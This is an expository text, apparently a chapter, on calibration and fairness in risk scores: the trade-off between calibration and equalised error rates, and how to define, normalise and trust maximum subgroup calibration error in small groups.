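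### Equalising only one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalised odds could survive if the scores themselves had to stay calibrated. They measured errors by average scores, using x as a generalised false positive rate and 1 − y as a generalised false negative rate. The equation from the proof then becomes

1 − y = (1 − p)/p × x.

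On a graph with one error rate on each axis, a group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line from perfect prediction to the point where everyone in the group gets its base rate as their score. Two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, so the lines meet only at perfect prediction. Unless prediction is perfect, the groups can match on either error rate or on a weighted sum of the two, but not on more than one of these at once.

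Matching even one error rate across groups can require making the score worse for some people. Suppose people without the outcome have an average score of 0.25 in one group and 0.20 in another, whose base rate is 0.30. If the first group's score can't be improved, the second group's average has to rise to 0.25. Pleiss and colleagues raise it by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of the second group with 0.30, which in this example means replacing half of them. The group's scores remain calibrated, and they prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error. They call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", which seems right, since half of the second group would lose an informative score at random and nobody in the first group would be better off.

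The method gave mixed results on three datasets. For predicting income, it equalised the generalised false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in false positives. For predicting heart disease, the weighted errors of middle-aged and older patients were already close, so little had to change. For COMPAS, equalising the groups' errors was impossible, because even if every white defendant got the white base rate as a score, white defendants who did not reoffend would still have a lower average score than Black defendants who did not reoffend. This doesn't contradict Reich and Vijaykumar's success on COMPAS, because they equalised the error rates of flags at one cut-off, not the average scores.

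### How accuracy changes the trade-off

Impossibility theorems say nothing about how large the unfairness has to be. Elzayn and Goldin filled this gap in January 2026 with an accounting identity for scores that are calibrated over the whole population:

miscalibration + imbalance = Brier score × [P(group 1 | Y = 1) − P(group 1 | Y = 0)].

Miscalibration is the difference between the two groups' outcome rates at the same score, averaged over scores. Imbalance is the difference between the two groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, averaged over outcomes. Both averages give more weight to scores or outcomes with many people and both groups well represented. The bracket is group 1's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget.

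In the table of two-valued scores, the group with the higher base rate makes up 62.5% of the people with the outcome and 41.7% of those without it, so the bracket is 0.208. Multiplying this by the Brier score of 0.174 gives a budget of 0.036. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so the miscalibration term is zero and all 0.036 must be imbalance. If the developer found better data and halved the Brier score, the imbalance would also halve. But if the developer forced the average scores to be equal without making the predictions more accurate, the same 0.036 would become miscalibration.

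Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other public datasets, on income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model with more and more input variables, and the total fell with the Brier score almost exactly as predicted. They then tried fairness corrections from two widely used software packages. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, so the total grew.

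The result is a strong argument for collecting better data before adjusting a score for fairness. But the identity adds signed differences, so an error against a group at one score can cancel an error in its favour at another, and people can be treated unfairly even when the total is zero. Better accuracy shrinks the total, but one of its parts can still grow.

### Which condition should give way?

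Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example about weather. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days a 0.8 probability of rain in city A and 0.2 in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A complains that the pessimistic forecasts hurt tourism, because A's sunny days had a forecast of 0.8 while B's equally sunny days had 0.2. But nobody could have known a year ahead which of A's days would be sunny. Even forecasting the true probabilities would have given the two cities' sunny days different forecasts, so unequal error rates are not by themselves a sign of discrimination.

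The example is convincing about forecasts but less so about punishment, because a wrong forecast does not harm the day it describes, while a wrong prediction can put a defendant who would not have reoffended in jail for months. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum sentence to people with a flag and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the two sentences. If a flag meant twelve months in jail and no flag meant none, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend served about 2.6 months more on average than white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

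Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

A false positive rate is an unreliable target, though, because it depends on who is in the group. If Broward County had also booked 1,000 Black people who scored low and never reoffended, the Black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 29% without helping any of the 805 people who were falsely flagged. All of these rates also rely on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime.

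*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the criterion by the decision. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This approach is sensible. For detention, it supports keeping the score calibrated and addressing error rates openly in the decision rule, where a court can see what it is giving up. In the book's invented example, equalising the error rates lowers accuracy only from 75.1% to 72.9%, but it lowers the PPV in one group from 68.5% to 53.9%, so nearly half of the people flagged in that group would be flagged by mistake.

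## How is the maximum subgroup calibration error defined and normalised?

No real score is exactly calibrated in every group, so holding a lender or a hospital to this condition requires a measure of how far a score falls short. The usual measure is the calibration error of the group with the largest error. Researchers scale each group's error in several ways, and the choice of scaling can change which group is worst, even when the scores and outcomes stay the same.

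### From bins to the worst group

The calculation begins with a table like Hallenbeck's for rain, with the average score in each bin and the share of its members who had the outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between these numbers, with each bin counting in proportion to the people in it. To find the error in a group g, the analyst does the same sum with that group's members only:

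ECE_g = Σ_b (n_gb / n_g) × |outcome rate_gb − average score_gb|

Here n_g is the number of people in the group and n_gb is the number of them in bin b. The maximum subgroup calibration error, or "max ECE", is the largest ECE_g over all groups in the collection.

In the first lending example, the 1,000 borrowers all scored 0.30, so they fall into one bin. Their ECE is 0 overall, 0.05 in group A and 0.20 in group B, so the max ECE is 0.20. When a group fills several bins, the formula takes the absolute value of each gap before adding, so errors in opposite directions cannot offset each other. For example, the group that passed degree-2 multicalibration had scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 and outcome rates of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55, so its ECE is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3, or 0.067.

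Some researchers combine the gaps differently. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) averages their squares, and notes that other work uses the average absolute gap, as in ECE, or the largest gap. Suppose one group's scores are off by 0.05 everywhere, while another's are off by 0.50 for a tenth of its members and right for the rest. Both groups have an ECE of 0.05, but the second group's average squared gap (0.025 against 0.0025) and largest gap (0.50 against 0.05) are ten times as large. ECE is the easiest to explain, but a group can have a low ECE even when a few of its scores are far off.

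### What the bins can hide

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, measured ECE with ten bins of width 0.1, a common choice. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the main alternative, bins that each hold the same number of people. The difference matters most when the outcome is rare. Under the Federal Reserve's narrow measure, only 3.4% of accounts went bad, so almost every score would fall between 0 and 0.1, and the ECE with equal-width bins would show little more than whether the average score was right.

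Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half of a group scores 0.32 and has a default rate of 40%, while the other half scores 0.38 and has a default rate of 30%. The bin from 0.3 to 0.4 has an average score of 0.35 and a default rate of 35%, so the ECE is 0 even though the score ranks the two halves in the wrong order.

Bin edges also make the ECE sensitive to tiny changes in scores. If half of a group scores 0.299 with a default rate of 40% and the other half scores 0.301 with a rate of 20%, a bin edge between the two scores gives an ECE of 0.101. Raising the lower scores by 0.002 puts everyone in the same bin and reduces the ECE to 0.001.

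### Smoothing instead of binning

Smooth ECE (smECE) removes the bin edges. At each point on the scale from 0 to 1, it averages the errors (outcome minus score) of people with nearby scores, giving more weight to closer scores. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale, with more weight where there are more people.

According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the weights follow a bell curve that folds back on itself at 0 and 1, because no score can lie outside that range. The analyst does not choose the curve's width. The method sets it equal to the smECE itself, so an smECE of 0.05 goes with a width of 0.05. Repeatedly halving the search range finds the value where the two are equal.

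For the group split between 0.299 and 0.301, smECE is about 0.009. A value this small is sensible because moving every score by 0.001 would make the group calibrated. It is less reassuring to a lender with a cut-off of exactly 0.30, who would still approve the riskier half and refuse the safer one.

Hansen and colleagues report the maximum smECE over groups alongside max ECE. They note that multicalibration predates smECE and was designed to reduce a binned error, so there is no theoretical guarantee that a correction method will also lower smECE. The review also warns against confusing smECE with two similarly named metrics, the smooth calibration error and "smooth ECE", which smooths the outcomes instead of the errors and uses a fixed width of 0.01.

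### The cumulative calibration error

The cumulative calibration error needs neither bins nor a blur. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, build on a statistic that Kuiper published in 1962. They line people up from the lowest score to the highest and keep a running total of outcome minus score, divided by the number of people. If the scores are too low over some range, the total climbs, and if they are too high, it falls. The error, which they write as D, is the highest point the total reaches minus the lowest:

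D = max_j C_j − min_j C_j, where C_j = (1/n) × Σ_{m ≤ j} (Y_m − S_m)

Here S_m is the score of the m-th person in line, Y_m is that person's outcome, and C_0 = 0. D also equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of scores, divided by the number of people in the group. In the group with scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the running total rises to 0.017, falls to −0.017 and returns to 0. D is therefore 0.033, which is the error of 0.10 at the middle score times the third of the group with that score.

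Guy and colleagues prefer this to ECE because any method that uses bins or smoothing involves a trade-off. Wide bins average away random noise but miss errors that change with the score, while narrow bins catch those errors along with the noise. They cite a proof that no choice of bins avoids this. But the cumulative error can understate miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel, and in the example D is only half the ECE of 0.067. If a group's scores were off by 0.05 in each of ten equally full bins, with the direction alternating from bin to bin, the ECE would be 0.05 and D only 0.005. This weakness seems acceptable because alternating errors are less likely in practice than scores that are consistently too high or too low over a long range, although a decision tree with a few distinct scores could produce them.

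### One population, three worst groups

To find the maximum, an analyst has to compare groups of very different sizes and decide how much weight to give size. Suppose 10,000 people all have scores just above 0.50 and each belongs to one of three groups, A, B or C. Scores are slightly too high in group A and too low in B and C. Because the error within each group runs in one direction, the group's ECE equals its cumulative error, apart from random variation.

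| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | |
| Gap between scores and outcomes | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | |
| Error per member (max ECE) | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 | C |
| Error averaged over the whole population | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.001 | A |
| Error in standard deviations | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | B |
| Error in standard deviations, rescaled | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.010 | B |

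Each rule can be written as the gap times some function of the group's share of the population. Max ECE uses the gap alone. The population average multiplies the gap by the share, so C's 0.10 becomes 0.001. The rescaled version in the last row multiplies it by the square root of the share, which for B is 0.3, so the weight it gives a group falls between those of the other two rules.

Max ECE measures error per member of a group, which matters to someone in the group because it reflects how wrong the scores are for people like them. In their 2026 benchmark, Futami and Ishida average each group's error over the whole population, then divide by the group's share of that population. They leave out groups below a minimum share, since a very small group can show a large gap by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original definition of multicalibration also measures errors relative to the group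 and sets a minimum group size.

**Error averaged over the population.** Later theoretical work often keeps the group's share of the population in the error. For example, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error as the largest group-weighted ECE. Multiplying the figures in the table by 10,000 gives 180, 72 and 10, the number of defaults by which the scores are off in each group. This definition is useful for finding where most of the mistakes are. Theorists also don't need to set a minimum group size, because a tiny group's weighted error is always tiny. The drawback for fairness is that C's error cannot exceed its 1% share, so it could never overtake A's.

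Futami and Ishida report this kind of error alongside max ECE, but take the largest error in any single bin instead of adding up the bins, which shrinks the figure further. If A's error were spread evenly over ten bins, the reported figure would fall from 0.018 to 0.0018. So if one paper reports a multicalibration error of 0.002 and another reports a max ECE of 0.10, we can't conclude that the first model is better.

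**Error in standard deviations.** Guy and colleagues divide each group's cumulative error by the amount of random variation to expect if the scores were perfect. In that case each outcome is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance S(1 − S), and the running total wanders without any drift. Its standard deviation at the end of the line is

σ_k = √(Σ S(1 − S)) / n_k

for a group k with n_k members. With scores near 0.50, this is 0.5/√n_k, or 0.0053 for A, 0.0167 for B and 0.05 for C. Dividing the gaps by these gives the fifth row of the table. C's value of 2.0 is unremarkable, because the cumulative error of a perfectly calibrated group averages about 1.6 standard deviations.

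Tax and colleagues distinguish whether miscalibration is large from whether there is statistical evidence of it. An error of 0.05 might be 20 standard deviations in one dataset and only 2 in another, and only the first would be clear evidence that the model is miscalibrated. Comparing errors in standard deviations across datasets is therefore not very informative. If group A had 36,000 members with the same gap of 0.02, its error would double from 3.8 to 7.6 standard deviations, although nobody's score would be any worse.

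Guy and colleagues therefore multiply by the standard deviation for the whole population, σ_0, which is 0.005 in the example. Their metric is

M = max_k D_k × σ_0 / σ_k

and it counts the whole population as one of the groups. This puts M on a scale from 0 to 1 and stops it from growing merely because the dataset does.

### Does the noise correction go too far?

Guy and colleagues tested M on census data from 134,094 Californian households, holding back a quarter of them for testing. They trained a model to predict whether a household had a tablet computer, then applied isotonic regression, a standard correction that replaces each score with the value of a rising step function fitted to the outcomes. They compared up to 1,000 automatically generated groups of at least ten households.

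| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative error, whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| M, adjusted for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest cumulative error in any group, no adjustment | 0.407 | 0.535 |

Without the adjustment, the model appears to get worse even though its accuracy and overall calibration improved, and Guy and colleagues call the unadjusted metric "completely useless". The unadjusted maximum came from groups so small that a perfect model would have had errors of about 0.2 in them, which implies that each group had the equivalent of fewer than 20 households.

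That verdict is fair for a search through 1,000 groups with a minimum group size of ten people, but it is too strong for max ECE in general. Hansen and colleagues used a short list of groups chosen in advance, for which a higher minimum is easy to set. The reasonable minimum depends on how large a group has to be for its error to be meaningful.

Guy and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment also has a drawback, which is that M gives less weight to small groups when groups are far from calibrated. In the Californian data, M before correction equals the error of the whole population, so the "worst group" was everyone. In the three-group example, C would need a gap of more than 0.24 to overtake B. Favouring large groups is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to fix next, since they give the clearest evidence. For an auditor asking whether some minority gets bad scores, it is a milder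 form of the problem that Himmelreich and colleagues found in weighting by size. An audit would do better to lead with the error per member and give the number of standard deviations beside it, so that a reader can see that C's gap is the largest but could easily be chance.

### Errors relative to the base rate

All of these rules treat a gap of 0.05 as equally bad at every score. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, object that the same gap is a larger relative error when the risk is low. With a tolerance of 0.05, a group with a score of 0.90 has a true rate of at least 0.85, so the score is at most about 6% too high. A group with a score of 0.30 may have a true rate of 0.25, which makes the score 20% too high.

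The same absolute calibration error also allows a larger ratio between groups' true rates when the score is lower. With an error of 0.05, two groups with a score of 0.30 could have true rates of 0.25 and 0.35, a ratio of 1.4. At a score of 0.06, the rates could be 0.01 and 0.11, so one group would be eleven times as likely to have the outcome. La Cava and colleagues, who study emergency admissions, worry that a doctor who notices such differences will learn to distrust the score for particular groups.

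Their remedy, proportional multicalibration, divides each gap by the group's outcome rate in that bin. This barely changes how the groups compare in the three-group example, because all the rates are near one half, and C is still the worst with an error of 17%. But a group with a score of 0.04 and a true rate of 0.02 has an error of 100%, even though its ECE is only 0.02.

Dividing by the true rate makes an underestimate count for less than an overestimate of the same size. A score of 0.04 for a group with a true rate of 0.02 has an error of 100%, while a score of 0.02 for a group with a true rate of 0.04 has an error of only 50%. The error of an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, while that of an overestimate has no fixed limit. This is the wrong emphasis for a clinic that offers care to high scorers, because underestimates are the errors that deprive people of care. Guy and colleagues describe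 a variant that divides by the score instead, which changes the two errors to 50% and 100%.

Outcome rates near zero also make the ratio very large, so La Cava and colleagues' correction algorithm skips any combination of group and bin with an outcome rate at or below a chosen floor. The floor needs to be low, or the algorithm will skip the low-risk groups it was meant to protect.

### What to report with the number

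A max ECE depends on the list of groups, the bins and the minimum group size, so it is hard to interpret if a report omits any of them. Adding a group can raise the maximum but never lower it. Hansen and colleagues defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, such as "Multiracial", "Seniors" and "Black Women" in census data on income. A max ECE of 0.05 over those groups is a weaker guarantee than the same figure over 1,000 groups.

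Testing more groups is not always better. Guy and colleagues generate groups by starting with everyone, picking an attribute at random, splitting people at the median of its values and keeping one half at random. They repeat this until the group would have fewer than ten members, keeping every group formed along the way, and then start again. In an analysis of 10,680 households in Orange County, the worst group after correction was defined by language, the sexes of the householders, two technical survey weights and whether the census bureau had filled in a missing answer about having a telephone. An engineer might learn something from this group, but it is hard to see who could complain of unfairness on its behalf.

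Analysts who rely on default settings may make some of these choices without noticing. By default, Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, part of the software that accompanies MCGrad, combines at most three attributes, considers groups of ten or more people, and stops after 1,000 groups. It also sorts any attribute with more than three values into coarser categories, so six racial categories would not produce six separate groups. It uses 40 bins for ECE, while Hansen and colleagues use 10.

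### Four meanings of "MCE"

The abbreviation MCE causes more confusion than any of these settings. In much of the calibration literature it stands for maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, usually measured over the whole population. In work on multicalibration it stands for multicalibration error, which has several definitions.

*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) defines MCE as the largest total error in any combination of group and bin. This total is not divided by the number of people, so it can grow with the data. Tax and colleagues define MCE as the largest cumulative error, measured in standard deviations. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), on bias in language models that grade answers, uses the same definition and describes the result as the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. Meta's software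 reports its MCE as an absolute error, a percentage of the base rate, a number of standard deviations and a p-value.

In the three-group example, the "MCE" could therefore be 0.01 (the gap in the only bin when all 10,000 people are pooled), 180 (the total error in group A), 4.8 (the error in group B, in standard deviations) or 0.024 (the same group B result, rescaled), depending on the definition used.

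The absolute form is the easiest to misread. Meta's documentation describes it as the worst calibration error in any group, and the percentage form as how far off the predictions are in the worst group. But the code computes the rescaled figure from the last row of the table. For group B it would give 0.024, or about 5% of the base rate, when B's scores are off by 0.08. The documentation's description is correct only if the worst group has the same standard deviation as the whole population.

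### Why take the maximum at all?

An average over groups would be less sensitive than the maximum to a single noisy value, but Hansen and colleagues reject it because groups differ in size and overlap, so an average would count some people many times and let large groups dominate. In the three-group example, the size-weighted average error is 0.026. Suppose a developer corrects A's scores perfectly but doubles C's gap to 0.20. The average falls to 0.009, so the developer can report that miscalibration has dropped by about two-thirds, even though the max ECE has doubled.

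The ratio of the smallest error to the largest is another common summary in fairness work, but it suits calibration badly. Errors of 0.02 and 0.10 give a ratio of 0.2, and so do errors of 0.002 and 0.01, although the second model's errors are ten times smaller. A model with an error of 0.10 in every group gets a perfect ratio of 1. Ratios make more sense for quantities such as approval rates, which have no correct value to compare each group with, whereas the correct value for calibration error is zero.

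The maximum can also miss differences in how results are spread across groups. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who study intersectional groups use the worst case by default and seldom justify it. They invented four patterns of results for four groups, each pattern with a lowest value of 0.1 and a highest of 0.9. In one pattern a single group stood apart from the other three, in another the groups split into two blocks, and in a third the values were spread out gradually. The worst-case measure, the largest difference between any two groups, was 0.8 in all four patterns and so could not distinguish them. Other summaries, such as the total of all differences or the share of differences above a threshold, ranked the patterns in conflicting orders.

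They then trained seven models on census income data and compared them across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one summary. In simulations, the rankings from different summaries also agreed less as the number of groups grew. The correlation between them, where 1 means the same order, was 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

Monnier and colleagues compared true positive rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) across groups, so their rankings may not carry over to calibration. The underlying problem still applies, because max ECE reflects only the worst group. A model with an ECE of 0.10 in one group and 0.01 in fourteen others has the same max ECE as a model with 0.10 in all fifteen.

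They advise choosing the summary according to the harm. For criminal justice, where they are most concerned about one group bearing a much higher risk of wrongful detention, they suggest the share of differences above a high threshold. For broad inequalities in income, they suggest the total of all differences.

For calibration, the maximum is the better headline figure. It matches the definition of multicalibration, which a score fails if it is miscalibrated in any group, and it identifies the group that needs attention. Guy and colleagues give much the same reasons for using it. But the analyst has already computed the error for every group, so publishing the whole table, with each group's size and error, takes almost no extra work. The table would show readers whether a model fails in one group or in all fifteen.

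## How much data does a subgroup need before its calibration error can be trusted?

A table of group sizes and errors doesn't show how much of each error is due to chance. Even if a score is perfectly calibrated for 50 patients, the number who fall ill will rarely match the scores exactly, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give six heads. The ECE counts every mismatch as error, so it comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated score, and higher in a small group than in a large one.

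### Why a perfect score looks miscalibrated

Take a group of n people whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and sort them into ten bins of about n/10 people. If the scores are perfect, the gap between the outcome rate and the average score in a bin averages zero over many samples. For a bin with scores near v, the gap's standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)/(n/10)). The ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, and a bell-shaped quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Across the ten bins, √(v(1 − v)) averages about 0.39, so

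expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × 0.39/√(n/10) ≈ 0.31/√(n/10).

This is close to 1/√n, which is easy to remember.

| People in the group | Expected ECE of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

An ECE of 0.05 is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration in a group of 400 but strong evidence in a group of 10,000. These figures assume ten bins. With 40, the default in Meta's software, the ECE expected from sampling noise alone roughly doubles.

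Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding. Estimates of a small gap fall on both sides of zero, and taking the absolute value makes the negative ones positive. Folding matters less as the true gap grows, because fewer estimates have the wrong sign. In a bin of 100 people with scores near 0.50, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.05. By their formula, the absolute estimate then averages 0.040 when the true gap is 0, 0.058 when it is 0.05 and 0.101 when it is 0.10. Small samples therefore exaggerate calibration error most for well-calibrated models.

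A study of 40,830 heart-attack patients shows how small samples inflate measured calibration error. The researchers trained a model on 8,830 of the patients to predict death within 30 days, then measured its error on random samples of the other 32,000. They used the integrated calibration index, which is similar to ECE but replaces bins with a smooth curve. The same model's average error was 0.0130 on samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 on all 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an error of about 0.0120 on samples of 500, so it would be hard to tell this model from a perfect one with samples that small.

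In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues studied the same bias in image classifiers. They generated artificial data from curves fitted to the outputs of real neural networks, so they knew the true calibration error. With 200 images and 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model repeatedly had a large ECE. Bins with equal numbers of images gave estimates closer to the true error. On real data, though, the two kinds of bin often give similar estimates. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the estimates differed by 0.01 on average.

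Binning can also underestimate calibration error. In a very large sample, the noise disappears but errors within a bin still cancel, so the best number of bins grows with sample size. Roelofs and colleagues propose adding bins as long as the outcome rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. They used calibration error to choose among three correction methods for each of ten classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by their estimator gave it for seven.

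### When the smaller group looks worse

The bias is especially troublesome in fairness audits because the groups an audit is meant to protect are often the smallest in the data. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs from Brazil. Among the 1,494 images with a recorded skin tone, light skin outnumbered dark skin by about 20 to 1. The models ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration metrics, including ECE, were worse for dark skin.

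Ricci Lara and colleagues then reduced the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, and the differences disappeared. Because discarding most of the data also makes a real difference harder to detect, they generated a million artificial cases with known probabilities and drew test sets of different sizes. ECE rose as the test set shrank, even when the scores were perfectly calibrated, which supports their view that the original gap was spurious. The calibration part of the Brier score hardly changed with sample size.

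The study's dataset had only about 70 images of dark skin, too few to show whether the scores were well calibrated for dark-skinned patients. By the 1/√n rule, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an average ECE of about 0.12 on all of these images together. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that matching group sizes can likewise greatly reduce an audit's statistical power.

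Binning code can further inflate the calibration error of small groups when many scores are tied. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes an audit of programs that detect faked videos, in which many videos had exactly the same score. Equal-sized bins have to split these ties, and some code splits them by their order in the file. If the file lists all the fakes first, even a well-calibrated score can produce one bin full of fakes and another full of genuine videos. After the auditors fixed the handling of ties, the ECE of every subgroup fell by a factor of two to four. The test data contained only 70 identities, too few to detect gaps of the size that remained.

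### Taking the worst of many groups

Max ECE adds a second bias, because the analyst takes the largest of many noisy estimates. For a perfectly calibrated score in a group of 50, ECE averages 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.035 across samples. The largest ECE averages about 0.20 among 20 separate groups of this kind and about 0.23 among 100. A group of 5,000 with a true calibration error of 0.10 would then rank below a perfectly calibrated group of 50.

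The Californian result of Guy and colleagues, in which noise dominated the unadjusted maximum, was typical of their experiments. They tested three models on four prediction tasks, each model uncorrected and with each of five corrections, for 72 combinations. The largest unadjusted error was seldom more than a few times what chance would produce in the same group.

In one comparison, Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, worsened the calibration of a model that predicted tablet ownership for households in Orange County. The cumulative error for the whole population rose from 0.04 to 0.26, and the noise-normalised metric M rose from 0.07 to 0.30. The unadjusted maximum was already high and rose only from 0.42 to 0.48, so an engineer watching that number alone could have missed that the correction had made calibration much worse.

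Testing many groups for statistical significance also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then with 20 separate, perfectly calibrated groups the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by the number of groups, which gives a significance threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but makes real errors harder to detect, particularly when groups overlap and their errors are correlated.

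### Remedies for an audit

The most direct way to judge a subgroup's calibration error is to estimate how much error perfectly calibrated scores would show in that group. The analyst keeps everyone's score, simulates a new outcome for each person using the score as the probability, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs that chance alone would produce given the group's size, bins and mix of scores. To account for the search for the worst group, the analyst also records the largest ECE across all groups in each repeat. An observed maximum ECE of 0.20 is no cause for concern if perfectly calibrated scores often produce one that large.

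Bootstrap intervals are more common. The analyst redraws people from the group at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the error each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the range of plausible values. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out two flaws when the quantity is an average of absolute errors. Taking absolute values makes chance errors in either direction count as positive, in the redrawn samples too, which pushes the whole range upward. The range also can never include zero, so even a perfectly calibrated score appears to have some proven error.

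One suggested method corrects each redrawn sample for folding by finding the true error that would, on average, have produced the observed one. The preferred version shrinks the whole curve of errors by a single factor, and returns zero if the observed error is no larger than chance would produce. For the heart-attack model, it lowered the average error in samples of 500 from 0.0130 to 0.0067, much closer to the 0.0039 it gave with all 32,000 patients. In simulations of truly miscalibrated models, with one common smoothing method, it removed 72% of the bias but reduced the typical distance between estimate and truth by only 2%. The correction is worth making when groups differ in size, but a small group's estimate remains noisy.

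Permutation tests suit comparisons between two groups. The analyst shuffles the group labels, recalculates the difference in ECE and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled groups keep their original sizes, so the size bias affects them too, and a real difference has to be larger than the differences between shuffled groups. It is best to shuffle labels only among people with similar scores. Outcomes are noisier at scores near 0.50 than near 0.05, so a group concentrated at 0.50 would otherwise look worse even if it were equally well calibrated.

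In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the average of score minus outcome in each group and keep its sign. This avoids the upward bias that comes from taking absolute values, and an interval for the average can include zero, although errors at different scores within a group can cancel. They use one part of the data to find groups of similar people and another to test them, so they never test a group on the outcomes that suggested it. Their intervals are wide enough to hold for all groups at once.

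They test a group only if it has at least 100 people, with at least ten expected to have the outcome and at least ten expected not to. The expected numbers come from the scores, so that an auditor cannot use the results to decide which groups qualify. When the outcome is rare, a group needs many more than 100 people to qualify. For example, at the 3.4% rate of bad accounts in the Federal Reserve's narrow measure, it needs almost 300 borrowers to have ten expected defaults.

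Modenesi and colleagues list groups that fail the rule as untested, which is much better than leaving them out. They also report which errors the data exclude. An interval from −0.01 to 0.03 excludes an average error of 0.05, while one from −0.12 to 0.14 excludes very little. Both intervals include zero, so an audit that reports only detected problems would treat groups with these intervals alike.

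In simulations with perfectly calibrated scores, the audit raised a false alarm in about 5% of runs or fewer in most designs. The rate for average errors rose to 9% when the data came from 150 units, such as hospitals, whose patients had correlated outcomes. An unusually bad year at one hospital can make its patients' scores look wrong together, so 1,000 patients from three hospitals are much weaker evidence than 1,000 from a hundred. However, strict rules can miss errors. In a test with real intensive-care records and separate hospitals for each stage, most of the patients with a planted error were in groups too small to test, and none of the methods compared located the error well.

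### Searching for a bad group without a list

All of these remedies test groups that someone has defined, so they can miss bad scores in a group that nobody thought to define. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, instead test whether any such group exists. They call a score strongly calibrated if it is right for every possible subgroup. Their test looks for evidence that, for some kind of person, the true risk differs from the score by more than a tolerance δ, such as 0.05.

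For scores that are too low, the test goes as follows:

1. The auditor splits the data in two and trains several models on one part to predict the score's errors from people's characteristics.
2. For each of these models, the auditor lines up the people in the other part, starting with those whose scores it predicts to be furthest below the truth.
3. Moving down the line, the auditor adds up each person's outcome minus their score plus δ, that is Y − (f + δ), multiplied by the predicted error.
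4. The test statistic is the highest total reached at any point, under any of the models.
5. To see how high the total would climb by chance, the auditor draws new outcomes with probability f + δ for everyone, repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, and rejects the score if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The running total resembles the cumulative calibration error, but people are sorted by predicted error instead of score. If a group has bad scores and a model has found it, its members come first, and the total climbs steeply before it flattens or falls. A later peak suggests that the problem affects more people.

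In the lending example with two races and two sexes, everyone had a score of 0.30, and checks by race and by sex found no miscalibration. A model trained on the errors in one part of the data could still discover that men of race A and women of race B default more often than their scores imply. Suppose the other part contains 500 of these people and 200 of them default. A tolerance of 0.05 allows for up to 175 defaults. The excess of 25 is 2.3 times its standard deviation of about 10.7, and chance would produce an excess at least that large only about 1% of the time.

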